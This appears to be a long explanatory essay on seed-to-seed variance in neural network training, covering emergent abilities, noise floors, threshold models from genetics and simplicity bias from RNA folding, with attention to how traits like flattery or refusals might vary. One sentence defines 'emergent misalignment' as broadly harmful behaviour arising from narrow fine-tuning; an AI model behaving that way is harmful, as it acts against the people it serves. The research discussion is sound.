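
Larger models reconverged faster. The smallest models ended training about as far apart as they began. The last phase starts as the models learn to use patterns from earlier in the same text. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that this ability may also stabilise training, though so far the evidence shows only that the two happen together.

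Agreement also depended on the kind of word. The models converged well on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of", but on rare words they finished training further apart than they started. They also diverged more on nouns, verbs and adjectives than on function words. This matters for dispositions because a flattering review presumably differs from a frank one more in words like "brilliant" and "muddled" than in articles and prepositions.

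### Initial weights and data order

A seed usually controls both the initial weights and the data order. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, varied these separately and together, training five models for each of the three conditions. The models had 300 million parameters, and the dataset had 200 million tokens. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied.

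If the two sources acted independently, their variances would add, and the standard deviation with both varying would be √(0.0076² + 0.0072²), or about 0.0105. The actual standard deviation was lower. Varying only the initial weights produced 86% of the variance seen when both varied, and varying only the data order produced 77%, a total of 163%.

The likely reason is that training amplifies small differences. Kim and colleagues cite earlier findings that a little instability is enough to cause most of the variation in a model's final loss. Once one disturbance has changed the course of a run, another does not make the outcome much more random.

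Lewontin's equation divides the variance into the effect of the initial weights, the effect of the data order and the interaction between them. Varying the weights with the order fixed captures the effect of the weights plus the interaction, and varying the order captures the effect of the order plus the same interaction. Since the three parts must add up to 100%, the interaction accounts for about 63% of the variance, the initial weights for 23% and the data order for 14%. Most of the benefit of a "lucky" data order is therefore specific to one set of initial weights. These shares are rough because each condition had only five runs. The 95% interval for the first standard deviation runs from about 0.005 to 0.024, so the experiment by itself does not rule out that the two effects simply add, without interacting.

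The spread in loss is also tiny compared with the loss itself, which is about 3.6 for a model of this size, according to the researchers' fitted curve. Yet models with nearly the same loss had learned different things, or combining their predictions would not have helped. When Kim and colleagues combined the predictions of three models that differed only in seed, the loss fell below 3.43, their estimate for a single infinitely large model trained on the same data. Average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 58.5% for one model to 63.0% for five combined. Averaging the weights of two models, instead of their predictions, gave an accuracy of 35.4%, which is close to guessing, so models trained with different seeds had evidently arranged what they learned in incompatible ways.

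### The noise floor

Test scores can vary between seeds even when the loss is stable. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using eight seeds. Scores varied by up to 4 percentage points on LAMBADA, where a model predicts the last word of a passage, and by up to 9 on FDA, where it extracts facts from documents. They still varied substantially when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights changed. Perplexity, which is calculated directly from the loss, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, were relatively stable. Allen-Zhu concludes that gains of about 2 points, which researchers often present as evidence for a new architecture, may be due to the seed alone.

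The spread that remains when only the seed changes is a noise floor. A difference between two single runs cannot be safely attributed to the setup if it is smaller than this. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, a study of a model fine-tuned to reason in Greek, measured its noise floor only after building five more datasets to try to raise the accuracy score. It then retrained one configuration with new seeds, found that the seed mattered more than any of its changes, and withdrew five conclusions.

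They also worked out how many runs they would have needed. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ points at the usual 5% significance level, each recipe needs about

*n = 2 [(1.96 + 1.28) σ / Δ]²*

seeds, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. With σ at 4.4 points, a difference of 6.3 points requires 11 seeds per recipe and one of 3.2 points requires 40. The team could not afford either. Three runs also give only a loose estimate of σ, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The one accuracy effect that survived was a difference of 6.9 points between recipes, which the researchers estimated from 15 separately trained models.

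Some of the variation was in the model's habits more than its abilities. On logic problems, the model had to label statements as true, false or unknown. In one case, a new seed cut the share of true statements it labelled correctly from 84.7% to 17.3% without affecting the other two classes. The model became much more likely to answer "unknown". The seed also affected how often the model failed to answer in the requested form, which happened only 3% of the time with the third seed. A user would notice both tendencies, but a forecast from the training setup could not have distinguished the three runs.

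The variation between seeds can be much smaller. In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested whether a short warm-up on artificial sequences of brackets improves a language model. They trained 3-billion-parameter models with and without the warm-up, using three seeds for each. Without it, the models averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 over ten benchmarks. The warm-up added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so any one pair of runs would have given nearly the same estimate as all three.

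On a test of grammar, however, the warm-up lowered the score by 0.3 points with one seed and raised it by 0.9 with another. The baseline itself varied by 1.6 points. The overall average is steadier partly because much of the random variation cancels out across its ten benchmarks and six checkpoints per run. A noise floor therefore depends on the measurement as well as the setup, and one measured for accuracy may not hold for flattery or refusals.

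### Variation that averages out and variation that does not

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, argues that much of the variation between runs is harmless. A test set is a finite sample, so two models can score differently on it because they happen to get different borderline examples right, even if they would do equally well on an unlimited supply of new examples. Jordan finds that ordinary training runs would differ very little in accuracy on such an unlimited supply.

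The size of the harmless part follows from calibration. Consider a task with two possible answers, A and B, and take all the examples on which a fraction *q* of runs answers A. The runs are calibrated as a group if A is the right answer for a fraction *q* of those examples. The average error rate on them is then 2*q*(1 − *q*), with half of it from runs that answer A when B is right and half from the reverse. On any one example, the variance between runs is *q*(1 − *q*), which is half the error rate. If the runs make their errors independently from one example to the next, the variance of the score on *n* examples is

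*Var = error rate / 2n*

For a model with a 10% error rate and a test set of 2,000 examples, this gives a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points between seeds, even if models from every seed would have the same error rate on a large enough test set.

The formula fits the ordinary test scores of the 100 BERT models quite well. Their error rate was about 16% on roughly 10,000 pairs, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 points and a gap of about 1.4 points between the best and worst runs. The actual gap was 1.2, though the task has three answers, so the formula is only a guide. It cannot account for the spread in scores on sentences with swapped subjects and objects. Independent errors on 1,000 such sentences would give a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points, and so a gap of about 8 points between the best and worst runs. McCoy and colleagues found a gap of 66. A model that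 failed on one swapped sentence was likely to fail on the others too, so a larger test set would not have removed that difference.

Jordan identifies a similar exception within ordinary test data. He fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases:

| | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation on the test set | 0.80 | 2.24 |
| Estimated standard deviation in long-run accuracy | 0.21 | 2.08 |
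| Share of test-set variance that is real | 7% | 86% |

The last row is the ratio of the squares of the first two rows. Subtracting the real variance from the total leaves a sampling component of about 0.8 points for both models, so nearly all of the extra variation in the larger model is real. For BERT-base, choosing the best seeds would have been almost useless, because the top 15% of seeds on the validation set, a separate sample of sentence pairs, beat the average by only 0.09 points on the test set. For BERT-large, a seed that did well on the validation set was more likely to do well on the test set.

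Jordan's argument is convincing for average accuracy on familiar data but less reassuring about dispositions. A disposition is a tendency that shows up across many situations, so if two models differ in one, their answers differ consistently in the same direction. Adding test questions makes the measurement of this difference more precise but does not remove the difference.

### Why so few large models have siblings

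It is unclear whether larger models vary less. Larger Pythia models reconverged more strongly, which suggests that they do. But both failed Pythia runs were at the largest size, and BERT-large had about 100 times as much real variance as BERT-base. The largest Pythia model in these comparisons is also tiny by current standards.

Few researchers have repeated the training of large models often enough to settle the question, and there is even less evidence about dispositions. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten 7-billion-parameter models trained with different seeds, but its owners had not released it. The Greek study is among the closest to a repeated test of alignment-relevant training in a fairly large model. It used three seeds and measured the language of the model's reasoning and its compliance with formatting instructions, not traits such as flattery or deception.

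The main obstacle to repeating training with different seeds is the computing power required. One of the 3-billion-parameter runs by Yamaguchi and colleagues took about 1,136 GPU hours (hours of work by one specialised chip), and they lacked the computing power to train most of their configurations more than once. The computation needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. By that rule, a single run of a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 19 million hours on the same chips, and ten runs with different seeds would take 190 million. A company with that much computing power would usually rather train one better model than ten versions of the same one.

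Repeating only the post-training takes far less compute and is the more realistic way to find out how much a model's refusals or flattery depend on chance. But like the 100 BERT runs, such an experiment starts every model from the same pretrained weights. It would miss any variation from pretraining, so its estimate of the noise could be too low.

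## Rules and abilities that appear in some training runs and not in others

Small models take little enough compute to train dozens or even hundreds of times, and their runs, like those of the 100 BERT models, can fall into groups that have learned different things. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) studies a case in which the choice of data largely determines which group a run falls into, unless the data is mixed.

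They trained small language models on artificial English with a 72-word vocabulary. The main task was to turn a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules give this answer. A linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, and a hierarchical rule, the correct one in English, moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules disagree about "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move":

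| Rule | Resulting question |
|---|---|
| Linear | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? |
| Hierarchical | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |

The hierarchical rule and the linear rule both work for every question in the training data, so the setup was underspecified. All the models scored 100% on new questions of the same kind. On sentences where the rules disagree, a model scores 100% if it follows the hierarchical rule and 0% if it follows the linear one.

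### Which data lead to which rule

The models were also trained to copy statements unchanged, and Qin and colleagues varied those statements. Some were centre-embedded, with a clause between the subject and its verb, such as "that doesn't sing" after "the unicorn". Others were right-branching, with any extra clause at the end. The models strongly favoured the hierarchical rule when the copying task had only centre-embedded statements, but none of the 50 seeds produced a model that learned it when the task was absent or had only right-branching statements.

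The researchers explain this by what a model needs to predict the next word. In a right-branching sentence, each verb comes right after its subject, so the model can predict the verb well enough from the neighbouring word. A centre-embedded clause separates the subject from its verb and adds another verb, so it becomes more efficient to track the sentence's structure. A second experiment, on changing verbs from past to present tense, gave a similar result. As the share of centre-embedded sentences rose from 5% to 50%, the model came to match the verb to its real subject rather than the nearest noun in most seeds.

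With mixed data the outcome depended on the seed. Qin and colleagues kept 50,000 questions and 50,000 statements in each dataset and changed only the proportions of the two kinds of statement. In a mixture with 10% right-branching examples, for instance, some runs settled at 100% and others at 0%. Still others never settled, and their accuracy on the disputed sentences swung up and down throughout training, even though the loss and the ordinary test scores stayed steady. The researchers measured this instability by total variation,

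*TV = (1/|T|) Σ |Acc_t − Acc_{t−1}|*

which is the average change in accuracy between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. A run that alternates between 20% and 80% has a total variation of 60 points. Its final score depends largely on when training happens to stop. Every stable run ended at one extreme or the other, whatever the mixture.

Qin and colleagues attribute the instability to competition between the two rules. In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra said that small events early in training can push a model in a direction it cannot recover from. That fits the runs that settled on one rule, but the unstable runs evidently stayed near the point where training could go toward either.

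The variety of the data also mattered. In one series, all the copied statements were centre-embedded, and the researchers changed only the number of distinct sentence structures. With fewer than five, the models applied the hierarchical rule to structures they had seen but could not extend it to new ones. With at least 50, they reliably learned the general rule. The outcome was predictable in both cases, but with 5 to 20 structures, too many to memorise and too few to teach the rule, training was unstable and the outcome was unpredictable.

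### Scores in two clusters

The same kind of split may explain some emergent capabilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and concluded that such abilities cannot be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. ("Emergent misalignment" has a different meaning: broadly harmful behaviour that follows from narrow fine-tuning.) But most scaling studies train only one model of each size.

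Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 models of each size to add numbers, using examples of length up to 35, and tested them at length 40. At many sizes, the scores formed a low cluster and a high one. As the models grew, the share of runs in the high cluster and the average score of those runs rose gradually, but the most common score jumped suddenly. In the same results, the researchers could pick out some seeds whose scores rose steadily with size and others whose scores jumped. But a seed number has no consistent meaning across sizes, because a larger network needs a different set of initial weights.

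One change in the distribution was abrupt. No run succeeded below a minimum size, and a cluster of high-scoring runs appeared as soon as the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Attention heads are the parts of the network that select which earlier tokens to use. Most runs succeeded only at sizes well above this minimum.

As an illustration, suppose that a failed run scores 5 and a successful one 95, and that the chance of success rises from 10% to 90% over five model sizes:

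| Model size | Chance of success | Average score | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 14 | 27 |
| Second | 30% | 32 | 41 |
| Third | 50% | 50 | 45 |
| Fourth | 70% | 68 | 41 |
| Largest | 90% | 86 | 27 |

The average score rises in a straight line, but no individual model scores 50. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump, which could come at any of four points. There is also a 41% chance that a larger model will lack the ability when a smaller one has it. Even a forecaster who knows the exact probability at each of the five sizes can explain only 32% of the variance between individual runs, which limits the correlation between forecasts and outcomes to √0.32, or about 0.57. Estimating these probabilities also takes many runs. If an ability appears in 10% of runs, there is a 35% chance that ten runs will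 all lack it.

To test larger models without training them from scratch, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, a family of openly published language models, and replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights. They then continued training on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, using 80 seeds. When 5% of the data was MMLU questions, most models with 0.5 billion parameters scored near zero because they did not answer in the right format. At 10%, one cluster of runs stayed near zero and another scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. Above 20%, every run scored around that level or better. The clusters therefore differed mostly in the ability to give a valid answer, not in knowledge of the subjects. Models with 1.5 billion parameters all reached about the guessing level or better with 10% MMLU data, but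 they also went through the data five times instead of twice, so size may not be the only reason.

Larger models do not always behave more alike across runs. Zhao and colleagues repeated the question-formation task with 90% centre-embedded statements. Scores for three-layer models clustered around 70%, apparently because the models were too small to learn either rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. In a counting task, the average score fell over part of the range of model widths as width increased, because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs kept improving.

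Reinforcement learning can produce similar clusters. In *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026), six of eight runs of one method succeeded, with scores between 0.69 and 0.91. The other two had stalled before a software error ended them. Stalled runs in these experiments mostly solved the easiest class of equation and fell into short loops of actions on new problems.

### What loss predicts, and what the metric hides

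Before this work, many researchers held that scale has smooth and predictable effects. The main evidence was scaling laws for loss. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted the formula

*L(N) = (N_c / N)^α*

where *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters and *N_c* is a constant. With their exponent of about 0.076, a model ten times larger has a loss about 16% lower, provided that it has enough data and training. OpenAI later used a similar curve, in terms of computing power, to forecast the final loss of GPT-4. According to its 2023 technical report, the company fitted the curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, made the forecast shortly after the run began, and was very close.

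Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a single ability may hardly affect it. If a skill matters for one token in 100,000 and lowers the loss on that token by 5, the average falls by 0.00005. In the 300-million-parameter runs by Kim and colleagues, the standard deviation of the loss between seeds was more than 100 times as large as that drop.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of metric. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument that accuracy can jump while the underlying token probabilities improve smoothly. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) illustrates the effect with a metric of the form *xⁿ*. If an answer counts as correct only when all ten of its tokens are right, and the model gets each token right with independent probability *p*, its score is *p*¹⁰. The score is 0.1% when *p* is 50%, 11% when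 *p* is 80% and 60% when *p* is 95%.

This explains some jumps but not all. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* objects that tasks such as modular arithmetic and French–English translation still show discontinuities. Zhao and colleagues note that, by Schaeffer's own count, about 8% of the datasets with the sharpest jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, remained emergent.

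A smoother metric may also measure the wrong thing. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) makes this point about the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. On four-option questions whose answers are evenly spread, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5. One that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, though both give the same probabilities whatever the question. The study therefore compares abilities with pretraining loss instead. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes the study's conclusion that abilities appear once the loss falls below a threshold, even under continuous metrics.

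The metric critique also doesn't explain why identical setups give different results. Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy on the addition task with the highest loss on any token in the answer, which is continuous, and the two clusters remained. On MMLU, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster for the loss as well (*p* < 0.001). The distribution of the models' ordinary training loss over the 80 seeds, however, had a single smooth peak, so training loss probably wouldn't predict well which cluster a run belonged to.

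Attempts to extend scaling laws from loss to test scores have had mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found that realistic changes to the data, the task or the experimental setup could change the relationship so much that the fitted formula no longer held. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites an estimate that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. It also describes evidence that loss tracks capability across model sizes and architectures when the pretraining data stays the same. Developers who change the data, as most do between models, have less evidence that loss will predict capability.

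### What changes inside the network

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined when abilities appear in the 50 Pythia runs. In one task, the model was given a list of numbers, then most of the same list again, and had to supply the next number. All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned to do this, but some runs at smaller sizes never did. The timing also varied from seed to seed, though larger models learned the task sooner on average.

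The probability of the right answer, a continuous measure, stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. At the same point, attention heads that had spread their attention almost evenly began to focus on particular earlier tokens. To test whether this caused the improvement, the researchers copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it. This recovered most of the improvement, and three other simple tasks gave similar results.

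The researchers could also make the right pattern harder to find in artificial tasks. In one, a model had to predict the next state of a row of cells, where each new cell depended only on its near neighbours. With 512 cells, no model made progress in 10,000 training steps, but when the researchers biased the models' attention toward the correct cells, the models learned immediately. More attention heads also helped, perhaps because each head is a separate chance to find a useful pattern. That would explain why larger models succeed earlier and more often, and why luck matters.

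Abilities can appear suddenly even when scaling laws are smooth, if the total loss reflects thousands of small skills that models learn at different times. Baherwani and colleagues favour this explanation, but they tested only elementary abilities in models with fewer than a billion parameters.

### Threshold traits and incomplete penetrance

Geneticists have a model for yes-or-no traits with continuous causes. *How do stochastic processes and genetic threshold effects explain incomplete penetrance* (Jenkins, 2024) traces it to a 1934 proposal by Sewall Wright, who wanted to explain why some guinea pigs in an inbred strain had an extra toe and others did not. In the model, each animal has a liability, the combined effect of everything that promotes the trait, and the trait appears if the liability exceeds a threshold. Penetrance is the share of individuals with a given genotype that show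 the trait, and it is incomplete if some do not.

If liability follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and the threshold is *T*, then

*penetrance = 1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ)*

where *Φ* gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. With a threshold of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, raising the mean liability from 87.2 to 112.8 raises penetrance from 10% to 90%. Every animal still either has the extra toe or lacks it. Doubling the noise would change those figures to 26% and 74%, making both genotypes harder to predict.

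In *Extensive intraspecies cryptic variation in an ancient embryonic gene regulatory network*, Torres Cleuren, Ewe and colleagues (2019) silenced *skn-1*, a gene that helps start gut development, in 96 naturally inbred strains of nematode worm. The share of embryos that still formed gut tissue ranged from 0.9% in one strain to 60% in another. Almost every embryo showed either strong gut development or none. The standard laboratory strain gave about 32% in trial after trial, even though the outcome varied from embryo to embryo. Some very closely related strains, however, had percentages at opposite ends of the range.

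Biologists have also found a measurable quantity that acts like a liability. In *Variability in Gene Expression Underlies Incomplete Penetrance*, Raj (2010) counted RNA molecules in individual mutant embryos and found that one gene's activity had become highly variable. *Uncertainty and certainty in cellular dynamics* explains that the mutation removes the activity of other genes that normally damp this variability. If the variable gene's activity passes a threshold, the gene switches on the master gene for the gut.

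Zhao and colleagues measured the share of runs that succeed, which is the counterpart of penetrance, but they did not measure a counterpart of liability. If one could be measured early in a run, developers could use it to decide which runs to stop. The attention patterns that Baherwani and colleagues found are a candidate, but they change at about the same time as the ability appears, so they may give little warning.

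### Stages that recur across seeds

Some of what models learn is much more regular. *Embryology of a Language Model* examines four seeds of a two-layer model with 3 million parameters. In the main run, the model first learned common pairs of tokens and then longer patterns. Some attention heads then began to track the previous token, and later others learned induction, which means continuing a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. A fifth stage has no clear interpretation yet.

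The researchers measured how each attention head affected the prediction of many different tokens, and drew a map that placed tokens with similar measurements close together. The maps for all four seeds had a very similar layout, which the researchers call a "body plan". However, different heads handled induction in different runs. Two heads in the second layer handled it in the first run, and a single, different head did in the second. A group of tokens related to counting spaces appeared on every map, though it formed in different ways. One could have correctly predicted that the model would learn induction in every run, but a guess at which head would be responsible would usually have been wrong.

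It may also be possible to predict when induction heads form. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a formula for this, based on the batch size and the length of text the model sees at once. The formula fitted well for three seeds in each of six configurations.

These findings are compatible with two-cluster outcomes if induction, like a canalized trait, is well above its threshold in the setups tested. But three or four seeds are too few to rule out occasional failures. If one run in ten never learned induction, four runs would still all succeed 66% of the time.

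## RNA folding and the bias of neural networks towards simple functions

Researchers who train a model with a few random seeds see only some of the outcomes that the setup can produce. For short RNA molecules, it is possible to list every outcome, because a computer can work out the shape of each possible sequence. A group of physicists has used this map from genotype (sequence) to phenotype (shape) as a starting point for a theory of what neural networks tend to learn.

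### From sequence to shape

RNA is a chain of four kinds of nucleotide, abbreviated A, C, G and U. It folds back on itself because some nucleotides bond with each other, mostly G with C and A with U. The pattern of bonds, called the secondary structure, strongly influences the molecule's three-dimensional form and so what it can do in a cell. In these studies, the nucleotide sequence is the genotype and the secondary structure, or shape, is the phenotype.

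Researchers write a shape as a row of brackets and dots. In "(((...)))...", the first three nucleotides bond with the seventh, eighth and ninth to form a hairpin, and the rest stay unbonded. A program predicts the shape by using measured energies for bonds and loops to find the fold with the lowest total energy. It finds the best folds of short stretches and builds longer ones from them, so it doesn't have to check every fold separately. Taking only the best fold is a simplification, because one sequence can generally fold into several shapes, as Manrubia, Cuesta and colleagues (2020) note in *From genotypes to organisms*, a review of genotype–phenotype maps.

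Dingle, Schaper and Louis (2015), in *The structure of the genotype-phenotype map*, analysed all 4²⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) RNA sequences of length 20. About a third of these form no bonds, and the rest fold into 11,218 shapes. The average is about 66 million sequences per shape, but 5% of the shapes account for 58% of the sequences, and the number of sequences per shape varies by ten orders of magnitude. For length 100, the expected range is more than 50 orders of magnitude.

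Because so many sequences fold into the same shape, many mutations change the sequence without changing the shape. All the sequences for one shape form its neutral set, and a neutral network is a group of them connected by single mutations. A population can drift across the network while keeping its shape, which brings new shapes within reach. In *The arrival of the frequent*, Schaper and Louis (2014) examined one shape with 460,557,583 sequences. Each sequence has only 60 single-mutation neighbours, but across the whole set, single mutations lead to more than 8,600 other shapes. Drift alone may not reach the whole set, because RNA neutral sets break up into separate networks, according to *Epistasis can lead to fragmented neutral spaces and contingency in evolution* (2011).

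The time a population takes to discover a new RNA shape is roughly inversely proportional to the fraction of sequences that fold into it. In simulations by Schaper and Louis, a common shape could therefore take over a population even when mutation could have produced a rarer, much fitter one, because the fitter shape did not appear in time for selection to favour it.

### Why common shapes are simple

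Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, give a general rule about which outputs of a map can be common:

*P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b)*

Here *x* is an output, such as an RNA shape, and *P(x)* is the probability that a randomly chosen input, such as a random sequence, produces it. *K̃(x)* is an estimate of the output's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. No general method can compute the true value, so the estimate comes from writing the output as a string of 0s and 1s and counting the distinct patterns that the Lempel–Ziv compression algorithm finds in it. The constant *a* sets how steeply the limit falls as complexity rises, and *b* moves the whole limit up or down. Both depend on the map but not on the output.

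Anyone who knows the map can run it on every input, list the outputs with their probabilities, and give each output a code, with the shortest codes for the most common outputs. An output with a probability of 1/1,024 needs a code of about 11 binary digits. The instructions for making the list, together with the code, form a program that prints the output, so the output cannot be much more complex than that program. A common output must therefore be simple if the map itself has a short description. RNA folding meets this condition because the same bonding rules apply to sequences of any length.

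A map that is itself complex does not necessarily favour simple outputs. In one such map, built from a 32-by-32 grid filled at random with 1s and −1s, some outputs were far more common than others, but their frequency was unrelated to their complexity. The rule sets only an upper limit on an output's probability, so a simple output can still be rare. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* finds that outputs far below the limit come from unusually simple inputs. Few inputs are that simple, so these outputs cannot make up a large share of the total.

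Dingle and colleagues tested the rule by folding 20,000 random sequences of length 55 and estimating the probability of each resulting shape. They calculated *a* = 0.32 from the estimated number of shapes and their maximum complexity, and used the sample only to set *b* = 3.2. At this value of *a*, ten extra units of complexity lower the limit on a shape's probability by a factor of about nine. The limit matched the data well, and even the default *b* = 0 gave a reasonable fit. The bias towards simplicity was much less clear for sequences of around ten nucleotides.

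### Shapes found in nature

Evolution doesn't draw sequences at random, so the map alone might be a poor guide to which shapes living things use. In *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*, Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues (2021) folded random sequences and natural ones from the RNAcentral database, grouped shapes that differ only in minor details, and compared the two sets.

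| Length | Possible shapes (approximate) | Shapes found in the database | Correlation of log frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10⁴ | 18 | 0.92 |
| 55 | 10⁷ | 63 | 0.93 |
| 70 | 10⁶ | 16 | 0.94 |
| 85 | 10⁸ | 25 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 10⁹ | 35 | 0.95 |
| 126 | 10¹² | 68 | 0.92 |

The grouping is coarser from length 70 upwards, so the number of possible shapes drops there. Between a thousand and a million random sequences were enough to produce essentially every natural shape, and shapes common in the random sample were also common in nature. Because the correlations use logarithms, a prediction for a single shape can still be off by a factor of several. For instance, the group that includes transfer RNA is over-represented in the database, which the researchers attribute to special interest in it.

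The same program folded both the random and the natural sequences, so its errors could inflate the agreement, but similar patterns appeared in a second database, Rfam, which infers shapes by aligning related sequences. Selection is more visible in other comparisons. Viroids, small circular RNAs that infect plants, have far more bonded nucleotides than expected by chance. According to Manrubia and colleagues, a typical random shape of length 399 has 230 bonded nucleotides and about 10⁹¹ sequences that fold into it, whereas a chrysanthemum viroid of that length has 280 and about 10⁷². *Random and Natural Non-Coding RNA Have Similar Structural Motif Patterns* also reports differences in the numbers of bulges, loops and bonds, so the map predicts the broad shape better than the details.

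### Weights as genotype

Ard Louis, an Oxford physicist who co-wrote the three studies with Dingle, also applied the theory to neural networks. In this version the weights are the genotype and the function that the network computes is the phenotype. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, call the relation between them the parameter–function map,

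*M: θ ↦ f_θ*

where *θ* is a complete list of weights and *f_θ* is the function that a network with those weights computes.

They wanted to find the source of the inductive bias that lets large networks generalise. A network with more weights than training examples can memorise even randomly assigned labels, so it could fit real data in countless ways that fail on new data, but it usually doesn't. If most of the weight settings that fit the data compute much the same simple function, almost any method of finding such a setting will arrive at that function. Treating the weights as the genotype could then help a developer forecast the result of training, even though it seems to leave training out.

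Their test network had seven yes-or-no inputs, two layers of 40 neurons and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs, so a function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, such lists. The network can compute almost all of them. The researchers drew up to ten billion random sets of weights, with no training, and counted how often each function appeared. If every function had been equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice. Instead, some functions recurred again and again, and the probability of the *r*-th most common function closely followed

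*P(r) = 1 / (r ln 2¹²⁸)*

which is about 1.1% for the most common one. All the common functions had low complexity, and changing the distribution of the random weights made little difference. A larger network that labelled 1,000 photographs showed a similar link between probability and simplicity, although there the researchers had to estimate the probabilities indirectly.

### Gradient descent compared with random sampling

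Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether training finds the same functions as random sampling. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent on small random batches of data. For a training set *S*, they compared two probabilities for each function *f* that fits it. One is the probability that SGD ends at *f*. The other is the probability that random weights compute *f*, given that they fit the training data:

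*P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S)*

where *P(f)* is the probability that random weights compute *f*, and *P(S)* is the total probability of all functions that fit.

In the main experiment, a network with two layers of 1,024 neurons learned to tell even from odd handwritten digits. The researchers trained it up to a million times on the same 10,000 images, starting from new random weights each time, and stopped each run when it made no errors on them. They then recorded its answers on 100 test images and counted two networks as computing the same function if all 100 answers matched. This allows 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, functions. It would take far too long to draw random weights until one set labelled all 10,000 images correctly, so they estimated the second probability with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches random networks exactly if the layers are infinitely wide.

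The two methods had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under random sampling. A few dozen functions made up 90% of the total for both, and their two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. Networks for classifying clothing and film reviews gave similar results, with more scatter in some cases. However, SGD made slightly more errors on the test images than random sampling did (1.88% and 1.61%), and the choice of optimiser, the exact rule for updating the weights, also had small effects.

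This forecasts how often each outcome will occur across seeds, without the need to train any networks, much as folding random sequences predicts the frequencies of natural RNA shapes. It cannot predict which function a particular seed will give. The definition of a function is also narrow, because the 100 test images come from the same source as the training images. Two networks that agree on all of them could behave differently on unusual input, as the 100 BERT models did on sentences with swapped subjects and objects.

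### Turning the bias down

In the earlier work, the researchers could not vary the bias towards simplicity, so some other property of the networks might have explained why they did well on new data. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, found that they could weaken this bias in networks that use the tanh function by increasing the initial weights, which makes complex functions more likely. They trained tanh networks on 64 of the 128 inputs from the seven-input task and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly.

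With small initial weights, the networks learned simple target functions well. With initial weights eight times as large, they did much worse and usually learned functions more complex than the target. Both did poorly on very complex targets. A learner that picked at random among all the functions that fit the training data did no better than chance on any target.

The weakened networks were still strongly biased, with their simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But the number of functions with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2^*K*, so there are about 2⁸⁰ times as many functions at complexity 100 as at complexity 20. If each function's probability falls as 2^(−*K*), the two effects cancel, and the network is about equally likely to produce a function of either complexity. If it falls only as 2^(−0.9*K*), the network is about 2⁸, or 256, times as likely to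 produce a function of complexity 100 as one of complexity 20.

The researchers then predicted how complex the trained networks' functions would be, using

*P(K|S) ∝ P(K) · (1 − ε(K))^m*

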